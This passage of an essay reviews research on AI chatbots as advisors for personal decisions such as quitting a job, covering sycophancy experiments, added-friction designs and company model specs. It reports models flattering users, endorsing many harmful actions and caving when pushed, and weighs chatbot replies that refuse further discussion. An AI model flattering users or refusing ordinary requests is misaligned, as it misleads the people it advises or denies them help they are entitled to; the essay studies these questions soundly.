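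*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen to people who followed AI advice on saving and investing for their whole lives. About 1,000 Americans wrote requests for advice, and the simulation assumed that they did what GPT-5.2 recommended every year. In the simulation, nearly everyone built up more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and invested in diversified funds, as standard economic theory recommends but many real people fail to do.

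After a job loss, the model recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them, a weakness that matters to anyone thinking of leaving a job. A more carefully structured request, which gave full details and mentioned lifetime planning, reduced this kind of problem. Each simulated request stood alone, so the study couldn't show whether ordinary users would have reached the same advice by asking follow-up questions. It also didn't test whether real people would follow the advice.

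In a field experiment, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based advisor through WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on their revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. The struggling owners were apparently less able to tell which advice to take.

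### Why a career or a divorce is hard to score

Nobody can look up whether a particular person should leave a job or a marriage. We see only what happens after the choice they made, and that depends partly on luck. Someone who resigns after careful thought may join a company that collapses within a year, while someone who resigns in a temper may end up with a very good manager.

Comparing groups can average out luck, but only if the groups are very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people in this position end up content if they leave and 50% if they stay. If researchers could randomly assign people to leave or stay, they would need a little under 400 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they can only assign the advice people get. If half the group would leave anyway and good advice persuades another tenth of the group to leave, the share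 who end up content rises from 55% to 56%. Detecting that would take nearly 39,000 people in each group.

Luettgau and colleagues found that, right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

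This is good evidence against a quick, general benefit from discussing problems with a chatbot, but weak evidence about the quality of people's decisions. A person who is right to resign may well feel worse in the third week. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show how they would have fared with a friend or by themselves.

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt had people who couldn't make up their minds about something important, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, toss a virtual coin. Those whose coin came up for making the change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than those whose coin came up for leaving things as they were. The participants were volunteers who rated their own happiness, so the result may not hold for everyone. But it suggests that people who are torn between two options tend to be too cautious.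 If so, an advisor that patiently helps someone deliberate for another month could be delaying a change they would be glad to have made.

Another approach is to score the advice instead of the decision. *When AI Gives Advice* had experts compare AI answers with the most popular Reddit answers to people seeking advice about their well-being. The experts ranked the AI's answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Experts can tell whether an answer overlooks something obvious, but they can't tell whether someone who asks about leaving a job will leave it, or will be glad they did.

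The standard a person uses to judge a decision can also change over time. Someone may leave a well-paid job for one with more free time and find, two years later, that they care less about money than before. They now think they chose well, but if they had stayed, they might have grown used to the salary and thought the same. An advisor that influences a person's values also influences how that person will later judge the advice.

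Poor feedback makes it harder to learn when to trust an advisor. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. When participants working with an AI received explanations from it and also learned how their decisions had turned out, they tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone. When they received explanations without learning the results, they tended to do worse than the better of the two. The comparison is tentative because the studies differed in other ways. It is still a reason for caution about large personal decisions, where a person can get any number of explanations from a patient AI but sees only one result, years later.

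### More deliberation or less thinking

The strongest argument for patient advice is that it helps people who have nobody else to ask. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the Claude users who relied on it heavily had no working support from other people, and most of the others had only partial support. Professional advice is often expensive, and Choukhmane and colleagues note that it can also be poor or biased by the advisor's own interests. Someone who works nights and can't afford a career coach can go through the notice period, the pension and the rent with a chatbot before deciding whether to quit, and return the next night with whatever they forgot. Without it, they might resign after one bad shift, or never seriously consider leaving.

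An AI advisor's patience can help only people who use it, and some barely do. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by NerdWallet, a personal finance company, which found that one in five Americans who followed AI advice about money acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question. Nearly a third of those who followed such advice said it had hurt their finances. A longer conversation might have helped these people.

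The case against patient advice is that people have to do some of the thinking behind a large decision themselves. A person may feel relieved when they imagine their last day at a job and realise they want to leave, or get annoyed when a friend criticises the company and realise they want to stay. These reactions can take time to notice. If the person types every doubt into a chat within a minute, they get a tidy list of considerations before they have worked out what the doubt was about. A friend who can't talk for a few days leaves them alone with the doubt, which is unpleasant but may be useful.

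No experiment has tested whether patient advice displaces this private thinking. The nearest evidence, which concerns habit, comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions of the AI drew on personal information or remembered earlier conversations. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed changed mainly because of repeated use, not this personalisation. Asking the AI for advice could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice. But everyone in the study used an AI, so some of these changes might have come from spending five days thinking about relationships.

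A person who thinks through a decision alone may go round in circles, overlook their pension or talk themselves into a grievance. A conversation can also prompt private thinking if the advisor asks a question the person can't answer at once, such as what they would miss about their job.

Whether more conversation helps therefore depends on what is still unresolved. If the person lacks facts, or has never had to explain the plan to anyone, it probably will, and a patient advisor makes that possible. If they know the facts but are unsure what they want, more arguments are less likely to settle the question. Most of the Claude users who regretted their messages had the second kind of problem. They had asked for help with what to say to a partner or relative, and the words they received didn't feel like their own.

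Researchers could test this without knowing which decisions were right. They could randomly assign people who are considering leaving a job to a patient AI advisor, a single session with the same AI, or the same amount of time writing down their thoughts alone. A few weeks later, without the chatbot, each person would explain their decision and answer an objection they had not heard before. If patient advice extends people's own thinking, those who had it should give fuller reasons and answer the objection better. If it replaces that thinking, they should remember what the chatbot recommended but struggle to defend it.

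## Agreement, challenge and the appeal of human advice

Suppose the person in the job example asks for the fifth time whether to resign tomorrow with no savings. The table shows how four advisors might reply, depending on whether they are patient and whether they agree.

| | Agrees | Challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | "Yes. Shall we write the letter?" | "I still think you need savings first. Shall we work out how much?" |
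| Impatient | "Yes, resign. Can we talk about something else?" | "No. I told you that on Tuesday." |

Experiments on sycophancy compare advisors that differ in how much they agree with the user. All of these advisors keep answering, so a difference in their effects must come from agreement. These experiments have not yet included advisors that stop answering, so they provide much more evidence about agreement than about patience.

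### How often AI agrees

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on three sets of messages: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

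Across the first two sets, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. On the general requests, human answers affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the figures were 0% and 51%. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The figure of 0% arises because the researchers chose only posts in which the forum had blamed the writer. The other rates exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only 885 replies to the general requests, so the 87% covers less than a third of the models' replies to them.

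Agreement was not always explicit. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model's reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

### What one agreeable exchange does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after endorsement than after criticism.

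| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had firm views, but agreement still raised their belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

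In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't alter the harmful effect of agreement, so warmth doesn't explain that effect. Patience can't explain the results either, because the first two experiments involved a single reply and both chatbots in the third answered all eight turns.

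However, the experiments had no neutral advisor, so the scores can't show whether agreement made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies but found that people often took them as quiet approval.

### Whether the human comparison was fair

In a letter to the journal *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that highly rated online comments may not capture how people advise each other in real life, where people also flatter each other. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Maier and colleagues object more sharply that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue.

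In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues said the results held when paid online workers made the judgments instead. They had wanted to compare AI with outsiders who have no stake in the quarrel, because many users see AI that way. They accepted that close friends might answer differently, and that nobody knows in which direction.

The objection applies to the 49% figure but not to the three experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. Another study also suggests that Reddit users' manners explain only part of the gap. When Maier and colleagues had an AI and human volunteers advise on the same charity donation, the AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations and the humans in 47%.

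The same transcripts suggest that people don't normally supply the missing challenge either. Human advisors openly challenged the plan in only 3% of conversations, and the AI never did. In about half of the human conversations, the advisor neither affirmed nor challenged it. These were strangers discussing a gift to charity, and a sister would have more reason to object if her brother planned to resign without savings. Still, someone who switches from a chatbot to human advice may get less approval without getting more criticism.

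### Agreement compared with no advice

Alternatives to an agreeable AI include critical advice and no advice at all. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary AI, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

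The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it pulled people away from their leanings. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

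The more sycophantic version weakened this benefit, which confirms that agreement reinforces what people already think. But it didn't drive people measurably further apart than having no chat did, seemingly because the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery.

This is easier to reconcile with the results on conflicts than it seems. An AI usually knows things about investing that the user doesn't. In a quarrel, it hears only one side and has no facts of its own to add, so there is less to counter its approval. Deciding whether to leave a job involves both kinds of question. A sycophantic chatbot might correct a user's mistake about the notice period and still endorse their view that the manager is impossible.

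### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and included the neutral advisor that the earlier experiments lacked. Their five studies had 3,075 participants. They report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

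In the first study, people said that when they seek advice, they want much more understanding from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64), but about the same amount of practical information. In the second, a sycophantic AI gave people more of the two things they especially want from someone close to them. They felt more understood than with a neutral AI (0.54) and got more recognition (0.73), with no detectable gain in information.

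In the third study, after one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand the same problem would take slightly more effort (0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26).

In the three-week study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, each 7 to 20 turns long. Most involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. The three AIs had the same instructions on tone and style, and none remembered earlier conversations.

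People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic-AI group would show a weaker preference than a random person from the neutral-AI group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The sycophantic-AI group was also less satisfied with its social life (5.51 points against 5.70, *d* = 0.20).

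These effects are small, and the second comes from a measure the researchers had planned as exploratory. People did not spend less time with others (*d* = −0.03) or feel less understood by them, and their intellectual humility did not change (*d* = 0.01). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral AI did. This result makes me-or-them thinking a less likely explanation for the lower satisfaction. It is also weak evidence that some of the effect in the earlier experiments on conflicts came from the critical replies, although those experiments measured how right people felt, not how much they blamed someone else.

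### A patient advisor that disagrees

The challenging AI pointed out flaws and contradictions in people's reasoning. It had the same number of conversations as the sycophantic AI and the same instructions on tone. It is the closest thing in this research to the patient advisor who says on Monday that the plan needs savings and still says so on Sunday.

About 84% of participants who talked to an AI completed all 12 sessions, and the share did not differ significantly between versions of the AI, though a $10 bonus encouraged people to finish. Emotional well-being was not detectably better with the sycophantic AI than with the challenging one. But people who were challenged felt less understood, found the conversations less helpful and were less inclined to act on the advice. An advisor can therefore be patient and disagree without driving people away, but it may have less influence on what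 they do.

People with a free choice may leave sooner. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two. Most of those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the opposite. Their participants rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a model that already had plenty, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues needed a second round of editing to remove approval from their neutral AI. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots give.

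### Perry's defence of friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote a commentary on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called *In defense of social friction* (2026). In an interview for Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry said of this friction that "it doesn't make us feel good" but that people learn from it. The argument has three premises:

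1. Friction with other people tells us when we are wrong.
2. We need that feedback to develop moral judgment and social skill.
3. An advisor that always affirms us removes it.

People who rely on such an advisor will therefore become worse at dealing with others if their conversations with it replace human ones rather than add to them.

The first premise conflates disagreement with unpleasantness. In the experiments on conflicts, criticism from a courteous AI was enough to make more people apologise, so people can learn that they are wrong without anyone losing their temper. Human displeasure, like an advisor's sigh, is also an unreliable guide. The premise is strongest when the displeased person is the one we have wronged. The girlfriend's anger about the two-year lie would carry information that no advisor has.

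The second premise is plausible but hardly tested. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, support a similar view with research showing that people remember material better if they struggle to recall and reorganise it, but that research concerns study, not friendship. They also note that effort seems to make an activity more meaningful only up to a point, beyond which it overwhelms people. More specifically, *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* suggests that someone who takes every question to an AI to escape human criticism never finds out that the criticism is bearable, so the fear persists. This idea comes from clinical theory about anxiety. The three-week study found no loss of humility, but three weeks is very short compared with the years teenagers take to learn how to apologise.

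The third premise is true of an advisor that always affirms, but ordinary chatbots don't always affirm. They sided with about half of the Reddit users whom the forum had blamed, and in the experiment on decisions they raised enough opposing points to shift people's choices. People with a sycophantic AI saw their friends as much as before, so the AI did not replace friends as a source of friction. But they felt they had talked about their problem enough, so they might have skipped a conversation in which a friend would have objected.

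Perry's argument is a reasonable warning about agreement, though the long-term loss of skill is still unproven. It gives much less reason to worry about patience, since an advisor that tells you for the fifth time that you owe your brother an apology is still giving you the feedback Perry values.

### What friction costs, and who can challenge

Friction also stops people from speaking. Many avoid human advisors out of embarrassment, and a junior employee whose manager snaps at questions learns how the manager reacts and stops asking. Zohar and colleagues accept part of this, saying it would be cruel to deny AI companions to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends. Someone with nobody to talk to loses little useful friction by talking to an AI. Zohar and colleagues worry more about adolescents, who are still learning to form relationships.

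A patient advisor can also raise objections that a tired friend withholds. By the fifth conversation about the job, a friend may say "do whatever you think is best" because objecting again would start an argument. That sounds like agreement, but it is closer to exhaustion. An AI doesn't give up its free time or risk a friendship by objecting, so it could raise the same objection again.

I think this is the better of the two replies, but it currently describes what an AI could do more than what most AIs do. The chatbot in the donation experiment never openly challenged anyone. Models also tend to give in when users keep pushing back, so an advisor that objects at first may later stop. Jessica Kidd at George Mason University is planning experiments on whether an AI can validate people's feelings and still challenge them, according to the university's *FRX*.

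### What a human advisor's patience tells us

People still prefer to take personal problems to friends, even if an AI is more patient and understanding. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong describes AI as "never tired" and "always patient", and people often rate its replies as more empathic than human ones. But ratings also depend on who people think wrote the reply. In the second experiment on conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The wording was the same, but participants rated the reply 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for integrity when they thought a person had written it. Agreement swayed them equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

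Perry (2026) argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that people value empathy partly because it takes effort and so predicts how someone will treat them later. In Perry's experiments, the more effort people thought a human had made, the more empathy and trust they reported. A friend who listens to the same story about a job for the fourth time after a long day would probably also help with the rent, but a chatbot's fifteenth reply is evidence only that it will keep replying.

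*The Machine Speaks* adds that effort may create care as well as reveal it. Nursing a partner through a long illness may make someone love them more. If so, a friend who gives up an evening to talk about the job becomes more invested in how it turns out. Asking a chatbot avoids burdening anyone, but it also gives nobody the chance to become involved.

Human patience is valuable partly because it is limited. An AI advisor with unlimited patience may give equally good advice, but it can't show people that it is using up any of that patience on them. This point concerns patience directly, unlike most of the findings on sycophancy.

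### Which effects belong to agreement

The rise in conviction and the fall in willingness to apologise resulted from the difference between agreement and criticism, because nothing else varied. So did the weaker preference for friends and family and the lower satisfaction with social life, at least to the extent that these effects were larger with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. A patient advisor that didn't flatter should cause smaller changes in all four.

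Other changes occurred even when the AI was not made more agreeable. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the neutral AI, though the increase was smaller than with the sycophantic one. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, two of the three groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The third group, whose AI drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, did not. The researchers suggest that this AI was more obviously a machine, and so seemed less like a substitute for a person.

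Patience could have caused these changes, since people had an advisor that gave them its full attention every day. Familiarity could also have caused them, as could the ordinary agreeableness of a model that nobody had told to flatter. Comparing a neutral AI with no AI would help, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of patience.

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests another possible effect of patience, that habits from effortless exchanges with AI could carry over to conversations with people. Someone used to repeating a question without apology might do the same to a colleague, who would mind. The evidence so far covers only short-term effects.

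Patience may matter most because it multiplies the effects of agreement. A flattering friend who soon gets bored can endorse a bad plan two or three times, while a flattering chatbot can endorse it every night for a month. A challenging chatbot can object just as often. An experiment to measure this would need all four advisors from the table, including the two that lose patience. The patient flatterer should do considerably more harm than the impatient one if the harm builds up over repeated conversations, but about the same if it occurs in the first.

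## Adding limits and friction by design

A designer who thinks a chatbot's patience does harm can change how much effort it takes to ask, how long a conversation runs, what the chatbot replies, or what the person does just before deciding. None of these requires the chatbot to be rude. But each also affects people who were using its patience well, so any burden on them matters too.

### Making it harder to ask

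In the simple model of asking described earlier, the first answer was worth 12 points, later ones were worth less, and each question to the chatbot took 1 point's worth of time. A small obstacle that added 1 point to each question would, in that model, cut the number of questions from eleven to five.

Someone who asks in order to calm a doubt may value every answer at 12 points, because the doubt keeps coming back. The same obstacle makes each question more tiresome for them but doesn't stop them. An obstacle of 11 points would stop them, but it would also keep the learner from asking even a first question. In this model, extra effort mostly deters the people who least need a limit.

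Real obstacles do change behaviour, as the effect of waiting time on follow-up questions showed. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six stronger obstacles, each applied to every message. Each of 24 people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote six with the altered chatbots, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone, and rated how far each text felt like their own. After doing arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

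| What the chatbot did | Feeling of ownership (1 to 5) | Reliably better recall than with the ordinary chatbot | Reliably better recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered normally | 2.00 | – | – |
| Hid its reply unless the user held down four keys | 3.00 | Yes | No |
| Asked for the user's own tentative answer first | 3.04 | No | No |
| Showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 | Yes | No |
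| Replied in one sentence | 3.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Required at least 20 words and wrote about half as many as the user | 3.92 | Yes | No |
| Replied only with questions | 4.25 | Yes | Yes |

All six obstacles also made the work slower and more demanding. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the one that required 20 words. Every altered chatbot took longer on average than writing without AI. People who wrote alone also felt the most ownership (4.71) and recalled the most. For a short paragraph that needs no research, writing without the chatbot would have been better than adding obstacles to it.

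The experiment doesn't show whether judgment improved, because nobody scored the arguments or planted errors for participants to catch. Remembering a text and feeling that it is one's own are signs of involvement, but people can also remember bad arguments.

Some participants put their effort into getting around the obstacle. One padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. Others found the exchange unfair, including one who complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Obstacles like these would be hardest on people who write slowly or in a second language, and a design that requires four fingers at the corners of a keyboard excludes anyone who can't use both hands.

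### Interrupting long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest taking a break during long sessions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires reminders from companion chatbots when the operator knows that a user is a minor. At least every three hours, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. No published study appears to have measured how either kind of reminder affects people's use of chatbots or their decisions.

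Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) tested a similar idea in online gambling, using data from 1.6 million sessions. They compared two messages that appeared after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. A simple message led 0.67% of the players who saw it to stop. One that also said that few people play for so long and that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time led 1.39% to stop. The content of the message made a difference, but more than 98% of players carried on either way. People asking about a job may be readier to stop than gamblers, but a reminder that only mentions the time is unlikely to do much for someone who badly wants another answer.

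Interruptions can work better on phones and social media. Chen and Gero review research in which goal reminders, delays and similar measures reduced mindless scrolling and helped people use the technology more deliberately, though they often found the measures annoying. Someone scrolling out of habit may welcome an excuse to stop, but someone in the middle of a worry usually doesn't.

Reminders based on session length also miss the pattern in the opening example. A person who brings up the same job fifteen times in a week may do so in fifteen five-minute chats, which would never set off a three-hour timer. Someone who spends one long evening going through a pension and a contract will get the reminder, even though they are learning something new every few minutes. A reminder tied to repetition would target the problem better, but the service would have to record what people ask about across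 conversations, which not everyone wants.

A hard limit burdens people most when they have no one else to talk to. When the chat closes, a person with friends can take the worry to one of them, but an isolated person may be left alone with it.

### Changing the reply

Shorter replies can lead people to send more messages. When Chen and Gero limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time, people sent an average of 6.04 messages per paragraph, compared with 2.13 with the ordinary chatbot. They asked for the advantages, then the disadvantages, then how to overcome the disadvantages, which seems to have helped them build their own text. For someone seeking reassurance, though, a short reply could just lead to another question.

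Replying only with questions produced the strongest sense of ownership, but it suited people who had not yet formed a view. One participant who already knew what to argue wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts" and found the questions frustrating. If someone needs to know their notice period, asking what they think it should be would not help either.

Wording also matters when a chatbot says something unwelcome, such as that the question has come up before. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested three ways for a chatbot to remind people of a resolution they were about to break. The 158 participants imagined, for example, that they had resolved to eat better after a diagnosis of high blood pressure and now wanted fast food. A direct chatbot told them what they should and shouldn't do. A polite one suggested an alternative with phrases such as "I respect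 your choice, but have you considered". The third pretended to let its disapproval slip, with an "um" or a half-finished criticism, and then corrected itself, which the researchers call verbal leakage. The table gives average agreement on seven-point scales.

| Reaction to the message | Direct | Polite | Pretended slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
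| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot provoked the least resistance and seemed the most persuasive, but some people found it boring. The pretended slip was livelier and funnier, but it angered people about as much as a plain order did. The average ratings were all below the midpoint of the scale, so no version made people very angry or persuaded them much. Participants only imagined the choice and saw one piece of feedback in each of two scenarios. A polite remark may become less effective when it is repeated. The polite messages also often gave a reason, such as that a meal would be healthier, while the direct ones mostly just gave orders, so the reasons may explain part of the difference.

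Users can also write their own rules. Most chat services accept a standing instruction, which they add to every new conversation. Someone who recognises their own habit could write:

> If I ask again whether to resign and nothing has changed, tell me so. Then ask what is making it hard to decide instead of giving me another verdict.

This copies what therapists ask of families. A relative who keeps answering the same anxious question agrees to stop, and instead says something supportive that doesn't settle the doubt. There is good evidence that changing the relative's behaviour can help. Eli Lebowitz and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 anxious children either to cognitive behavioural therapy or to a programme in which only the parents saw the therapist and learned to stop accommodating the anxiety. The children in the two groups improved about equally. But those parents had a therapist's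 help for weeks, and their children couldn't seek reassurance elsewhere as easily as a chatbot user can start a new chat.

No published trial appears to have tested the chatbot version, and there are reasons to doubt that it works unaided. Hailey, the anxious patient in Armstrong's case report, told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers and still came back for confirmation. Models tend to give way when users keep pushing, so an instruction the user wrote while calm may fail when they later send a desperate message. The user can also delete the instruction. And the chatbot may mistake a real question for another request for reassurance. If the person asks again because their manager has just offered them a transfer, the reply "nothing has changed" is wrong and insulting.

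A standing instruction is attractive mainly because the person it limits has chosen it. When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many wanted to switch between reflective questions and direct help. ChatGPT's Study Mode, which guides students through a problem rather than just giving the answer, is also optional. Optional limits respect people's choices, but they also let people drop a limit just when they need it.

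Designers can also make a chatbot disagree more. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, nearly everyone who used the challenging AI stayed in the study, but the AI left people feeling less understood.

### Committing to an answer first

Other designs keep the reply the same but make people think before they see it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others chose first and could then revise, had to wait for the suggestion, or had to ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation immediately.

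People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that went by user ratings would drop them. The benefit was larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so keeping these designs would mostly help customers who were already inclined to think.

A recent experiment by Zhi and colleagues tested the idea in open-ended work with a language model. According to Chen and Gero, it found that early access to the model could anchor which information and positions people later considered. Starting alone could lead to better critical thinking, but only when people had enough time. Chen and Gero's own version, which asked people for a tentative answer before each chatbot reply, raised frustration the least of their six obstacles, but it was also the only one that didn't reliably improve recall. They suggest that after people had contributed an idea,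 the chatbot could still give them a nearly finished text to adopt.

When people answer before seeing the chatbot's advice, their errors should also be less like the chatbot's, which makes combining the two views more useful. If they see the advice first, their opinion may lose information it would otherwise have contained.

A person deciding about a job could write down which way they lean, how strongly and why. It's probably better not to show the note to the chatbot at first, since chatbots tend to lean the way their users do. The person can also compare the note with their view a week later. Writing it takes only a few minutes, but it may be hard for an anxious person, who might be asking the chatbot because they can't bear to commit to anything.

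Raising the stakes also changes the moment of decision, but in the film-question experiments, paying people for accuracy restored only a little of their willingness to say "I don't know".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies discuss reliance in their published documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not encourage people to use it or depend on it when that isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", as when someone asks for code and has no wish to learn programming. Claude should give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while also showing that it cares about the person having other support.

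Whether a person would later value the conversation is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply while they are still talking. Someone who has asked about a job fifteen times might later say that the talks got them through an awful week, or that they wasted it, and Claude can't tell which. Ratings given on the spot don't settle it either, since Claude users tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, until they had acted on those conversations and regretted it.

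OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the agency guidance aims to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

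The Spec also warns against too much intervention. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. OpenAI says a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

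According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), OpenAI wants GPT to encourage users' ties with other people where this fits the users' goals, and not to replace those ties or turn a request for help into a lecture. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI counts both simply ordering the cake and flatly refusing as mistakes. In the approved reply, GPT asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

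A good advisor might handle a repeated question in a similar way, but the cake example is easier because the user asked for the limit. It is harder to decide how to respond to a fifteenth message from someone who never asked to be stopped. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Most of the Spec's rules are also defaults that users and developers can change. When Wang tested four models, including one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, they pointed out reassurance seeking in at most 38% of replies. The OpenAI model predated the October revision, so newer ones may do better, but the Anthropic model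 came out after the constitution.

### Four replies to the fifteenth message

Suppose the person writes for the fifteenth time in a week, "Should I leave my job?" The chatbot has access to the earlier conversations and could reply in any of these ways:

- "There are good reasons on both sides. The main reasons to leave are..."
- "I won't discuss this decision with you any more."
- "Honestly, I'm getting tired of this question."
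- "You've asked me this fourteen times since Monday, and the last new fact was the bonus on Wednesday. Has anything changed since then? If not, we could talk about what makes it hard to decide."

No experiment has compared these replies, so any verdict on them has to rest on related evidence.

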